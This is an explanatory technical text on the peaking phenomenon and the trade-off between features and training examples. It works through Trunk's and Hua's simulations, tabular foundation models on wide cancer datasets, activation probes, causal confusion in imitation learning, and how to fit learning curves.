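The term d/n grows in proportion to the number of features and eventually becomes much larger than H. The error then rises towards one half, even though every added feature carries some information.

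| Features (d) | Means known | n = 20 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4% | 6.1% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 16% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 33% | 18% | 1.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.03% | 43% | 35% | 13% |

By this formula, the best number of features is about 40 for 20 examples, 157 for 100 and 1,350 for 1,000. All three are larger than n, whereas least-squares regression fails when d reaches n. Trunk's classifier can use more features than examples because it is given that the features are independent and have equal variance, so it does not have to estimate their correlations. Going past the best number also raises the error only slightly at first. With 100 examples, the error stays below 4% from 20 features to 1,000.

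Duin reran the example on 37steps with 25 training examples per class and three classifiers. Each classifier's accuracy rose and then fell as features were added. The nearest-mean classifier, which assigns a case to the class with the closer average, did best because the classes differ only in their means. A linear support vector machine and Fisher's linear discriminant did worse. Fisher's discriminant also estimates correlations between features, although the features in this example are uncorrelated, and its error rose sharply at exactly 50 features, the total number of training examples.

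He then shuffled the first 1,000 features, and the peak disappeared. In random order, each new feature adds the same signal on average, so the signal grows in proportion to d, while the noise from estimating the means grows only as √d. Shuffling also removes the good results that came before the peak. For 50 examples, the formula gives an error rate of 2.7% with the 85 most useful features and 7.7% with all 1,000. With 85 features chosen at random, the error rate would be about one in three.

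Peaking in Trunk's example thus depends on the analyst adding features in order of usefulness without building that order into the classifier. Duin considers this unrealistic. When he shrank the later features so that they counted for less, the peak disappeared and the error with all the features was lower. An analyst with real data would seldom know the order well enough to do this.

### Correlation and the best number

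Trunk's features are independent, but gene activity levels are correlated. Hua and colleagues ran a much larger simulation to see how the best number of features depends on correlation and the classifier. They tested seven classifiers with up to 30 features and 20 sample sizes from 10 to 200. For most classifiers, they drew 25,000 training sets for each combination of sample size and number of features, and tested each fitted model on 200 new cases.

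Hua and colleagues simulated data from three models. In the linear model, two normally distributed classes have the same spread and different means, so the ideal boundary is flat. In the nonlinear model, one class has twice the variance of the other, which makes the ideal boundary curved. In the bimodal model, one class forms two clusters on either side of the other class. They divided the 30 features into groups, with equal correlation inside each group and none between groups, to imitate sets of genes that the cell regulates together.

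Correlation between features had a large effect on the best number of features for linear discriminant analysis, the method behind Fisher's discriminant. This method estimates the mean of each class and a covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. In the linear model with slight correlation (five groups of features, with a correlation of 0.125 inside each group), the best number was 12 for n = 30 and 19 for n = 50. With high correlation (0.5 between all features), it was only 3 for n = 30 and 4 for n = 50.

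An approximation by Deev from 1970 explains these numbers. For two equally large samples, its main part is close to

error ≈ Φ(−½ × √(δ⁴ × (n − d)/(nδ² + 4d)))

where δ² is the squared distance between the class means, measured relative to the spread of the data. The factor n − d comes from estimating the covariance matrix, and the 4d comes from estimating the means. In the linear model, d features with a correlation of ρ between every pair have a δ² proportional to

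d/(1 + (d − 1)ρ)

δ² keeps growing with d when the features are uncorrelated, but with ρ = 0.5 it cannot exceed twice its value for a single feature. Three features already reach 75% of that limit and four reach 80%, so further features add little signal but as much estimation error as before. For n = 30, the formula gives an error of about 29% with 3 features and 39% with 20. It reproduces all four of the simulation's best feature counts to within one.

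For uncorrelated features, Hua and colleagues put the best number at about n − 1 and say that this agrees with a 1978 result by Jain and Waller. That cannot be right if n is the total number of examples, because a covariance matrix estimated from n examples across two classes is not invertible when there are n − 1 features. Jain and Raudys (1992), in *On Training Sample Size and Complexity of Artificial Neural Net Classifier*, quote the 1978 result with the number of examples per class in place of n. The best number is then about half the total number of examples, or 15 features for 30 examples and 25 for 50, which agrees with Deev's formula.

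The same reasoning gives a break-even rule for classification, similar to the one for regression. If the covariance matrix is known, n replaces n − d in the formula. A group of k new features that multiplies δ² by r then lowers the error if

k < d × (r² − 1) + nδ² × r × (r − 1)/4

Suppose the hospital has 100 patients and 10 features with δ² = 4, for which the ideal error is 16%. Adding features that together raise δ² by 10% lowers the expected error if there are at most 13 of them, or at most 5 if the hospital also has to estimate the covariance matrix. Uncorrelated features that are all equally useful always satisfy the rule, so when the covariance matrix is known, accuracy keeps improving as more are added. The peak at n/2 therefore comes entirely from estimating correlations that are zero.

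Correlation can either reduce or increase the value of extra features. Hua and colleagues made all correlations positive and shifted all the means in the same direction, which is an unfavourable combination. In a 1967 note included in Agrawala's collection, Elashoff and co-workers cite a result by Cochran for two normally distributed features that are both higher in the same class. Negative correlation between them always lowers the error, while positive correlation raises it unless it is very strong. Elashoff and co-workers show that these rules can fail for yes/no features, where positive correlation may lower the error and negative correlation may raise it.

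### Other classifiers

No single number of features was best for all seven classifiers in the simulation by Hua and colleagues. The histogram rule, which counts examples in cells as Hughes's classifier does, could use only a few features because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. The linear support vector machine showed no peaking up to 30 features, they reported. A support vector machine with a curved boundary (a polynomial of degree 6) peaked below 30 features only when the features were uncorrelated and the sample was quite small. Hua and colleagues concluded that where there is no peak, one can safely use many features even with a small sample.

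More data did not always raise the best number of features. The performance of a three-nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the three most similar training examples, did not peak within 30 features in the linear and bimodal models. In the nonlinear model with a correlation of 0.25, its best number was 9 at n = 100 and 10 at n = 5,000. An analyst using this method could find the best number on a modest sample and keep it as the data grew. Keeping the number fixed in linear discriminant analysis on uncorrelated features would waste most of the new data.

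For the perceptron, a single artificial neuron with a linear boundary, error fell, rose and then fell again at some sample sizes as the number of features grew. With 10 examples, it showed no lasting rise even at 400 features. The usual account, in which a classifier first underfits and then overfits as features are added, does not explain this pattern. The second fall resembles double descent, although Hua and colleagues described it only as a ridge in the error surface.

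Peaking also occurs in networks with a hidden layer. Jain and Raudys trained such networks by backpropagation on two normally distributed classes. They measured the error on 1,000 new cases and averaged it over 60 training sets. As they added features, the error fell and then rose when each feature was much less useful than the one before, but peaking did not occur when usefulness declined very slowly.

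Their explanation is that each hidden unit forms one piece of the boundary, and only some of the training examples determine where that piece goes. With N examples per class and a small number of hidden units, h, about N/h examples per class determine each piece. The best number of features should therefore fall as the hidden layer grows. Jain and Raudys expected this to change in larger networks, where several units learn from the same examples. They thought the number of inputs might then matter less than the number of hidden units, but did not test this systematically.

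Adding hidden units without adding features can also make accuracy peak and then fall. Jain and Raudys cite a letter-recognition network whose error was lowest, at 2%, with about 50 hidden units and levelled off at 5% with more. The effect was modest in simulations by Baum, which they also discuss. With 20 inputs and 4,400 training examples, going from 10 hidden units to 80 raised the error from 10.8% to 14.3%. Doubling the examples to 8,800 had a larger effect, cutting the error of a network with 20 hidden units from 12.2% to 5.0%. A VC bound would have required about 2.2 million examples for the same 5% error.

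These networks were tiny by modern standards, and the experiments did not vary the penalties on the weights or when training stopped. The results show that a network's performance can peak as it receives more inputs, but they do not show where the peak would be for a modern network with tuned regularisation.

### When the data choose the features

In the simulations so far, the researcher fixed the order of the features in advance. Analysts with hundreds of candidate measurements usually rank them on the training data, which changes the feature curve. When Duin ranked Trunk's features by how well each one performed on the training data, the error fell much sooner than when the features were in random order, and the systematic peak disappeared, leaving only some wiggling. He notes on 37steps that no classifier can rule out peaking, because a weak feature may look good by chance and receive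 a large weight.

Sima and Dougherty studied features selected by an algorithm in 2008, using many combinations of data models, selection methods and classifiers. As the number of features grew, the error sometimes fell and then rose, sometimes levelled off and sometimes kept falling slowly over a long range. They warned against applying results for features added in a fixed order to features that an algorithm has selected.

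Some reported peaks may not be real. Reunanen (2004), in *A Pitfall in Determining the Optimal Feature Subset Size*, found that a small subset may often appear to beat the full set only because the researchers did not use an independent test set. There are far more subsets of medium size than very small or very large ones, so a search is most likely to find subsets that score well by chance in the middle of the curve. A simulation can easily avoid this error by generating new test cases.

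Artificial distributions can be much simpler than real data. In the models of Hua and colleagues, every feature differs between the classes by the same amount, and none is irrelevant. A gene-expression study may have 20,000 features, most of them useless for the diagnosis, with correlations that don't fall into neat groups. The normal distribution also leaves out extreme values, missing measurements and mislabelled cases. Simulations can prove that peaking is possible and isolate its cause, but they can't show how common the necessary conditions are in medical practice.

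Hua and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with gene-expression data from 295 breast-cancer patients, of whom 115 had a good prognosis and 180 a poor one. For each number of features from 1 to 30, they searched for a good subset using all 295 patients. They then trained six of the classifiers on random samples of up to 40 patients and tested them on the rest, repeating this 1,000 times. Because the search had used the test patients, the experiment measures the error from training a classifier on a good set of features, but not the added error from having to find that set.

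All six classifiers began to overfit somewhat at between 10 and 20 features. The curves for the support vector machines were nearly flat, especially the polynomial one, while linear discriminant analysis performed much worse with too many features. These results roughly matched those for correlated artificial data. Hua and colleagues warned against rules of thumb generalised from specific cases, because the best number of features depends strongly on both the classifier and the distribution. For small samples, they preferred a classifier that tolerates too many features, since an analyst can only guess at the distribution.

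## Adding and removing features in real datasets

Researchers cannot calculate the Bayes error for real data, but they can add or remove features while keeping the training examples fixed, then measure the error on held-out cases.

### Noise features and rotation

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, added and removed features in 15 classification datasets with 5 to 54 numerical features, training on at most 10,000 examples from each. They compared two kinds of neural network with random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Resnet is a fully connected network with shortcuts that let signals skip layers, and FT-Transformer is a network that gives each feature its own embedding. They searched about 400 settings per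 dataset, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the differences between models.

They first ranked the features by their importance to a random forest and removed the weakest. Boosted trees lost little accuracy when half the features were gone. Trees trained only on the removed half did poorly, so those features were mostly uninformative. Had the features been redundant, these trees would have predicted well. Removing weak features narrowed the gap between Resnet and the other methods, while adding columns of random numbers widened it.

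With 10,000 examples, adding 50 irrelevant features to a linear regression that already has 50 raises its expected squared error by only about 0.5%. A neural network can combine the same features in many nonlinear ways, which gives it more opportunities to fit noise.

Grinsztajn and colleagues then randomly rotated the features in each table. Resnet's accuracy hardly changed, but the other methods lost so much that the ranking reversed, with Resnet first, FT-Transformer second and the trees last. This fits Ng's theorem that rotation-invariant learners cannot use the original axes. When the researchers removed the less informative half of the features before rotating, FT-Transformer and the trees lost less accuracy. Part of the trees' advantage therefore came from ignoring whole columns, which they cannot do once a rotation has mixed noise into all of them.

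The benchmark excluded any table with more than one feature for every ten examples. It therefore shows that noise features can hurt a network even when data are fairly plentiful, but it does not cover a hospital dataset with 500 features and 100 patients.

### Noise features in a search for new particles

Finke, Hein and colleagues (2023), in *Back to the Roots*, ran similar tests on a problem where the signal is rare. They trained classifiers to distinguish two samples of simulated Large Hadron Collider collisions. One sample contained only known physics, and the other contained about 120,000 ordinary collisions and 772 that produced a hypothetical new particle. Half the data was used for validation, so each training run had only about 386 examples of collisions that produced the new particle.

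The score is the fraction of new-particle collisions that a classifier keeps, divided by the square root of the fraction of ordinary collisions it keeps. A classifier that keeps 30% of new-particle collisions and 0.04% of ordinary ones scores 0.3/0.02, or 15, so the new particle stands out about 15 times more clearly than before the selection. Selecting collisions at random never scores above 1.

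With four physical features, boosted trees reached a score of 15 and a fully connected network did somewhat worse. Adding five columns of random numbers reduced the network's best score to below 4. The boosted trees lost much less performance and still beat random selection with 50 noise columns. A random forest and two older boosting programs were less robust, losing much of their performance with ten noise columns. The researchers kept the network's design unchanged as they added noise, so a network tuned to resist it might have done better.

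Adding real measurements could also hurt the network. Six added ratios that describe the internal structure of particle jets made the network much worse and the trees better. Replacing all the ratios with the ten quantities used to calculate them raised both methods above their original scores. The ten quantities contain all the information in the ratios, so the network's performance depended on the form of the features as well as their content. With 56 features, the trees scored about 40.

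A feature's usefulness also depends on the target. For a second hypothetical particle, two of the four original features carried almost no information. The network was then no better than random selection, while the trees still gave a modest gain.

As expected, rotating the four features halved the trees' score, and with three added noise columns the rotated trees did no better than chance. Rotation lowered the network's score only slightly, and it stayed above chance with or without the noise columns.

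### Models pretrained on synthetic tables

Tabular foundation models have replaced tree-based models as the strongest methods on ordinary tables. They are trained on very many other tables before being applied to the user's data. *TabPFN-3* reports a test by the model's developer, Prior Labs, on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets. The model won more than 80% of its comparisons with tuned versions of XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM, the leading boosted-tree programs.

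Prior Labs pretrained TabPFN-3 entirely on synthetic tables. A generator draws a random causal graph, in which some variables influence others through random functions. It picks several variables as features and one as the answer, then produces rows of values. The network takes the whole table as input, with some of the answers hidden, and predicts the hidden answers. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. This repeats for millions of tables. López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026), in *TabOmics*, give the number as about 130 million for an earlier model, TabPFN v2, and 2.5 million for the best version of their own small model, TabOmics.

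Pretraining in effect teaches the network a procedure for learning from tables, and the weights stay fixed afterward. The hospital supplies the data for its 100 diagnosed patients and one new patient, and the network predicts that patient's diagnosis in a single pass.

The mix of tables that the generator produces is called the prior. Pretraining optimizes accuracy averaged over those tables, so the network learns to approximate the best prediction rule for a table drawn from the prior. Duin proved that extra features never raise the average error of such a rule, but a foundation model can approach that rule only for the kinds of table in its prior. A measurement that agrees with the diagnosis in 60 of 100 patients is fairly good evidence if it is one of 5 candidates, but very weak evidence if it is one of 18,000. Pretraining only on narrow tables doesn't teach a network how much to discount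 such evidence in very wide ones.

TabPFN stays accurate despite noise within the range its developers built it for. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, TD Bank, 2026) tested it with 1,500 synthetic training examples and two informative features. Its accuracy stayed high and stable as random features were added, raising the total from 4 to 512. For linear regression, going from 8 features to 512 would raise the expected squared error by about half. TabPFN's performance also held up when as many as 128 of the 512 features were nonlinear functions of the two informative ones. However, two strong features and 1,500 examples make an easy problem. Even with 512 features, this test had about three examples per feature, while gene data can have dozens of features per example.

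### Widening the prior for cancer data

*TabPFN-Wide* (Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues, 2025) tests datasets far outside the prior. Each of the main datasets records molecular measurements of tumours from a few hundred patients, and the task is to predict the tumour's subtype. These tables have more than 14,000 features, although TabPFN v2 was designed for up to 500.

The researchers adapted the model by continuing its pretraining for 10,000 steps on wider synthetic tables. Each table started with 40 to 400 examples and 50 to 350 features. The generator then added features until the total reached a random target, which could be up to 5,000 in the main version. A new numerical feature was usually a weighted sum of a few original features plus noise. In about half the cases, the generator discarded the original features, so the model had to recover the signal from noisy mixtures.

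The comparison uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a yes/no diagnosis, this is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With several subtypes, researchers usually calculate AUROC for each subtype against all the others and average the results.

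| Cancer | Features | TabPFN v2 | TabPFN-Wide | RealMLP | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 18,206 | 0.733 | 0.971 | 0.966 | 0.967 |
| Colon | 17,261 | 0.710 | 0.954 | 0.932 | 0.911 |
| Glioblastoma | 18,614 | 0.794 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.954 |
| Lower-grade glioma | 14,260 | 0.973 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.986 |
| Ovarian | 14,229 | 0.836 | 0.981 | 0.970 | 0.974 |

On breast cancer, TabPFN v2 put about 27% of pairs in the wrong order and TabPFN-Wide only 3%. But RealMLP, a conventional neural network with settings tuned in advance, and a random forest did almost as well as TabPFN-Wide without any pretraining, and the differences between these three are within the margin of error. TabPFN v2 therefore failed because its learning procedure did not suit such a wide table, not because having 18,206 features made the problem especially hard.

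Kolberg and colleagues also made narrower versions of the same tables by merging similar features. As the number of features rose, TabPFN v2 became much less accurate, while TabPFN-Wide remained stable.

Some of the improvement may have other causes. The extra pretraining used a different generator of synthetic tables, because the original is not public. The researchers also switched off TabPFN v2's default grouping of features and ran every foundation model without its usual ensemble, which averages predictions over differently prepared copies of the table. In a later comparison by López-García and colleagues on 23 cancer tasks, TabPFN-Wide led TabPFN v2 by 0.039 AUROC without an ensemble and by 0.021 with an eight-member ensemble. The wider prior still helped, but by much less than in the breast-cancer results.

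A suitable prior may not be enough either. TabICL, a foundation model that compresses each row before comparing patients, did not improve when Kolberg and colleagues gave it the same extra training. They could not tell whether the cause was the model's architecture or a mismatch with the synthetic tables.

### What redundancy among genes contributes

A random forest can handle 18,206 features from a few hundred patients partly because gene measurements overlap heavily. López-García and colleagues measured this on eight tasks with between 12,042 and 20,531 genes. They trained logistic regression on genes picked at random and on the genes TabOmics ranked highest, using only the training patients for the ranking.

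| Genes used | Random genes | Top-ranked genes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.782 | 0.926 |
| 50 | 0.884 | 0.955 |
| 100 | 0.911 | 0.954 |
| 500 | 0.945 | 0.962 |
| All | 0.953 | 0.953 |

A model trained on 500 random genes, less than 5% of the total, came within 0.008 of the AUROC of a model trained on all of them. Information about the subtype must therefore be spread widely across the genes, which resembles the linear model in which every feature is a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables. Selecting genes can greatly reduce the number of measurements, but here it improved accuracy only slightly. The best 50 genes gave an AUROC of 0.955, almost the same as the full set.

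These tasks are unusually favourable because researchers defined several of the subtypes from gene activity. The breast-cancer subtypes, for instance, are defined by the activity of 50 genes. The task is harder when the features are copy numbers, which record how many copies of each gene a tumour has. Averaged over five cancers, logistic regression with an elastic-net penalty reached an AUROC of 0.731 on copy numbers, compared with 0.877 for TabOmics.

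Adding independent noise hurts performance more than adding redundant genes. In another test, López-García and colleagues generated tables with 50 training examples and three, five or seven informative features, and filled the remaining columns with noise. TabOmics's AUROC fell from 0.764 with 200 total features to 0.702 with 5,000 and about 0.64 with 20,000 or more. TabPFN-Wide's fell from 0.781 with 200 features to 0.548 with 20,000 and 0.484 with 30,000, which is no better than guessing.

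That result conflicts with Kolberg and colleagues' claim that their model scales past 30,000 features at any noise level. Their test used synthetic genetic variants, only a few of which affected the outcome. As they added variants with no effect, TabPFN-Wide and XGBoost lost the least accuracy, while TabICL's accuracy fell towards chance. With 50 examples and independent noise, the problem may have been harder.

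The widest table in a model's pretraining does not determine how many features the model can handle. TabOmics was pretrained on tables with at most 3,350 features and still beat guessing at 30,000, whereas TabPFN-Wide was pretrained on up to 5,000 and did not. At 30,000 features, TabPFN-Wide's attention weights, which measure how strongly the network draws on each feature, still ranked the informative features about as well as TabOmics's did. TabPFN-Wide seems to have detected the right features without being able to use them for prediction. Thousands of small contributions from noise features may together have outweighed the few large ones from informative features.

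### Models that read only some of the features

TabPFN-3 splits wide tables among the members of an ensemble. Each member uses at most 200 features by default, and the program averages their predictions. Prior Labs tested this on its own benchmark, the six wide datasets described at the start. With 32 members, TabPFN-3 had the best normalised AUROC. But 32 members can use at most 6,400 features, less than a third of the 22,215 in the widest dataset.

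Adding ensemble members improved the result by covering more features. With the same number of members, an older model, Real-TabPFN-2.5, could do slightly better than TabPFN-3. Prior Labs, the developer, suggests that this is partly because each member of the older model reads up to 500 features. The benchmark is small, and Prior Labs chose the datasets and ran the test itself.

López-García and colleagues, who also have their own model to promote, report a larger comparison that includes the newer TabPFN-3.5 and covers 46 wide tasks, most from cancer research. With eight ensemble members each, TabOmics had an average AUROC of 0.943, TabPFN-3.5 had 0.942 and TabPFN-Wide had 0.936. XGBoost scored 0.915 and a random forest 0.914, both without tuning. Many of the tasks share patients, so they amount to far fewer than 46 independent tests.

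TabOmics uses every feature, while eight members of TabPFN-3.5 together use about 6,000. TabPFN-3.5 therefore did not use some of the features on 29 of the 46 tasks, yet it matched TabOmics almost exactly. Even a single member, which uses at most 768 features, scored 0.929. The most likely explanation is that many features are redundant.

Compressing the features is an alternative to leaving some out. *GOTabPFN* (2026) describes a method that orders related features and compresses them before passing them to an unchanged TabPFN-2.5. Its gains over other TabPFN variants were largest on the harder and noisier datasets, and small where accuracy was already near its maximum. The method tries 150 settings for each dataset, so it is somewhat less convenient than a model that needs no tuning.

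Compression has to be learned from data too. In *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks*, Nakerst, Brennan and colleagues (2026) gave TabPFN-3 small photographs from 100 classes, with each photograph as a row of 12,288 pixel values. The model could use only about half of these values, so they also tried reducing each row to 200 principal components. With fewer than 20 examples per class, this did not help, because the components estimated from so few images were too noisy. With 100 examples per class, it raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points, from 11.2%.

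Giving TabPFN-3 every part of the image in compressed form made little difference. Nakerst and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is that the model has no built-in information about how pixels form an image. It reached 98.6% accuracy on handwritten digits, which are much simpler, from 784 raw pixels with 2,000 examples per digit.

### Pretraining as a substitute for data

Pretraining gives a foundation model information about how features tend to relate to answers and how often they are useless, which it would otherwise have to get from the training examples. This should matter most when data are scarce. *TabICLv2* (2026) tests the idea by cutting a large collection of datasets down to 16 training examples each and ranking the methods on every dataset.

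On classification, the pretrained models Real-TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2 had average ranks of 4.0 and 4.1, where lower is better. Extremely randomised trees, which average many trees as a random forest does, had an average rank of 4.5. RealMLP, a neural network trained from scratch, averaged 6.0, and XGBoost averaged 6.6. Pretraining therefore gave a clear advantage over RealMLP but only a narrow one over extremely randomised trees.

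Synthetic tables contain no facts about medicine, so a model pretrained on them still has to learn from the hospital's own patients which genes matter for a disease. In the noise test with 50 examples, TabOmics lost accuracy as features were added, even though its pretraining had included noisy and irrelevant features.

### Probes on a language model's activations

Pretraining can also produce the features themselves. A language model represents each token of text at every layer as a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to detect a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, has 3,584 activations per token at each layer, while a researcher may have only a few dozen labelled texts to train a probe on.

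In their 2025 paper *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues examined whether selecting a few features helps. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates the activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. A probe might then need only a handful of features, and the number of labels it needs could grow with the logarithm of the number of candidate features.

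The researchers built probes for 113 yes/no classification tasks, including versions with few labels, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Their sparse probes used only the autoencoder features whose averages differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with standard methods applied to the raw activations, including penalised logistic regression and boosted trees. The sparse probes did better on some datasets. But when the researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, adding sparse probes to the options did not consistently improve results. This is the relevant test for practitioners because they don't know in advance which method will do best.

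A team at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion a month later in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A probe on about 20 autoencoder features did well on requests like those in training but distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds. An ordinary linear probe on all the activations did well on both.

These results make sense if the activations already separate the two classes along a direction of high variance. A penalised linear probe can then find that direction from few labels, despite having thousands of inputs. The probe is rotation-invariant, but this does little harm because the individual axes of the activations mean little on their own. Selecting autoencoder features helps only if the autoencoder has isolated the concept, and apparently it often has not.

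### Features that mislead in use

More data of the same kind reduces the harm from irrelevant features. It may not help with a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not where people use the model.

Suppose the hospital moves patients to a special ward as soon as a doctor suspects the disease. The ward matches the final diagnosis in 95% of its records, while the best blood test is right in 85%. A model that relies on the ward will be wrong for only 5% of held-out patients. If the hospital uses it to screen new arrivals, who are all still in the general ward, the model will classify everyone as healthy and miss every case. Ten times as many records would make the model even more likely to rely on the ward, and cross-validation would not reveal the problem because the held-out patients come from the same records.

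*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2019) studies this problem in models trained to copy an expert's actions from recordings. In its main example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next, so the light predicts the driver's actions accurately. A model that learns to brake when the light is on will do well on the recordings. But when the model drives the car, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it may never start braking. A model trained without the dashboard in its input has to rely on the view of the road instead, and drives better.

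Adding the expert's previous action to the inputs had the same effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games. The imitators became better at predicting the expert's actions in held-out recordings but scored worse when they played. In some tasks they needed many more demonstrations to match imitators without the extra input, and in others they never matched them.

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that uses a different kind of data. They train one network to work with any subset of the inputs, then choose a subset by asking the expert about a few informative situations or by letting the network act and comparing its scores with different subsets. The equivalent for the hospital would be to test models with and without the ward as an input on newly arrived patients.

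Pretraining on tables does not protect a foundation model from misleading features, because the model also learns from the examples the user supplies. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine such models on data from different groups than the training examples. One task was to predict high blood lead levels in children from households at a different poverty level. AUROC usually fell, by up to 0.06, and no type of pretraining made a model especially robust. The experiment does not isolate the effect of misleading features, because the new groups may have been harder to predict. Its comparison of pretraining types is also doubtful, because it counts TabPFN-3 among the models pretrained on real data.

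## Learning curves for small and large feature sets

For linear regression with independent features, a formula gives the sample size at which extra features start to reduce the error. For other methods and for real data, analysts have to measure this sample size. They can plot two learning curves for the same cases, one with a small set of features and one with a larger set, and see where the curves cross.

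### How to measure the curves

Suppose the hospital has 300 diagnosed patients, with 5 routine measurements and 45 further blood markers for each. It could find out whether the markers are worth including as follows.

1. Fix two nested feature sets, the 5 measurements alone and all 50. Because the rich set contains the small one, any difference in error comes from the markers.
2. Set aside 100 patients as a test set and base no decisions on them.
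3. Draw training subsets of 25, 50, 100 and 200 from the other patients. Doubling the size each time puts more points where the error changes fastest.
4. Repeat the draws, perhaps 50 times at each size, and train both models on the same subsets.
5. Retune both models on every subset, using cross-validation within the subset.
6. Measure the error of every fitted model on the test patients and average over the draws.

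Retuning the penalty matters most for the rich set. A penalty tuned on 200 patients will probably be too weak for 50 features and 25 patients, which makes the markers look worse than they are. Other steps that learn from the data, such as selecting features or filling in missing values, must also use only the training subset. Yan and colleagues accept fitting such steps to the whole dataset when choosing a model for data already in hand, but not when estimating how much data a task needs.

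Averaging over repeated draws reduces the error that comes from the choice of training patients, but not the error from the choice of test patients. If the two models disagree on 15% of patients, the difference between their error rates has a standard error of about 4 percentage points on 100 test patients. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 1,500 test patients. Every draw of 200 patients from a pool of 200 contains the same patients, so the spread between draws can't measure how much results at the largest size depend on the choice of training patients. With so few patients, the hospital might do better to test on those each draw leaves out. Viering and Loog describe this as a good alternative that wastes no cases, although the test results are then not independent.

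### Fitting a formula

The usual formula for a learning curve is

error = a + b × n^(−c)

where n is the number of training examples. The constant a is the error the method would reach with unlimited data. The rest is the estimation error: b sets its size, and c sets how fast it shrinks. Halving it takes 2^(1/c) times as much data, which is twice as much for c = 1, four times for c = 0.5 and 32 times for c = 0.2. Richer feature sets tend to have a lower a and a higher b.

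Some researchers fit a straight line to the logarithms of the errors, which is simpler but leaves out the constant a. The fitted curve then falls towards zero error, which is unattainable in most real problems. Estimating all three constants requires nonlinear least squares.

Viering and Loog report that many comparisons of formulas favour the power law, but not all. In a study of decision trees on 121 datasets, at least one candidate formula fitted 86 learning curves well. An exponential formula fitted 64 of these best, and the power law 13. Viering and Loog advise trying several formulas and checking each against points left out of the fit.

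### An example with a crossing at 400

In an invented example, the small set's error is 0.20 + n^(−1/2) and the rich set's is 0.15 + 2n^(−1/2).

| Training examples (n) | Small set | Rich set |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34.1% | 43.3% |
| 100 | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| 200 | 27.1% | 29.1% |
| 400 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 800 | 23.5% | 22.1% |
| 1,600 | 22.5% | 20.0% |

A pilot study that stops at 200 patients finds the small set ahead at every size. It would be a mistake to discard the markers for good, because the rich set's error is falling twice as fast. When both curves have the same exponent c, they cross at

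n = [(difference in b)/(difference in a)]^(1/c)

which is (1/0.05)², or 400.

The hospital has to estimate these constants from the pilot. Suppose it measures the gap between the curves at 50, 100 and 200 patients, and already knows that c is 0.5. If the measured gap at 200 is 1 point too large and the other two are exact, the fitted crossing moves from 400 patients to about 695. If it is 1 point too small, the crossing moves to about 285.

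The exponent c adds more uncertainty. A curve with c = 1 can match the true gap exactly at 50 and 200 patients and miss it by only 0.6 points at 100, but it puts the crossing at about 1,650. With c = 0.25 the match is even closer and the crossing is at about 335. If c is set to 1 and the pilot also overestimates the gap at 200 by 1 point, the fitted curves never cross. The pilot is good evidence that the markers don't help at 200 patients and that their disadvantage is shrinking, but poor evidence about whether they will help at 400 or 2,000. The hospital should therefore measure the curves again as it recruits.

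### Curves for molecules and tumours

Chemists can compute almost any number of features for a molecule, so they often compare feature sets in this way. In *When Does Conformer Geometry Help?*, Cheng, Jin and Zhang (2026) trained boosted trees on two feature sets. The first was a standard "fingerprint" of 2,048 yes/no features, which record which small fragments a molecule contains. The second, richer set added 261 features that summarise 50 computed three-dimensional shapes of the molecule.

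Whether the extra features helped depended on the property. For the energy released when a molecule dissolves in water, the fingerprint alone did better with few molecules, but the rich set overtook it at about 440. For solubility, the rich set did better at every sample size. For an electronic property and a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, the rich set did worse at every sample size, with no sign that more data would make the extra features help.

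The crossing at 440 is approximate, since each point averages only three runs and the whole dataset has 642 molecules, about 510 of them available for training. But the rich set's lead at the full training size is probably real, since it reduced the error by 13.5% in a separate comparison with ten runs. When Cheng and colleagues increased the number of raw shape measurements from 256 to 2,048, the error rose steadily.

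*Recursive evaluation and iterative contraction of N-body equivariant features* (2020) reports curves for a longer series of feature sets, using methane molecules with their atoms in many different positions. The simplest features describe one neighbour of the carbon atom at a time, the next describe pairs of neighbours, and so on. With simple features, the error of a linear model stopped falling at a fairly small training size. Each further set in the series delayed this levelling-off and lowered the final error, though by less each time. The error of a neural network using the same features did not level off, and it was much lower than that of every linear model when data were plentiful. A review, *Physics-inspired structural representations for molecules and materials* (2021), adds that this flexibility reduces accuracy on small datasets. Making the model more flexible therefore has much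 the same effect on the learning curve as adding features.

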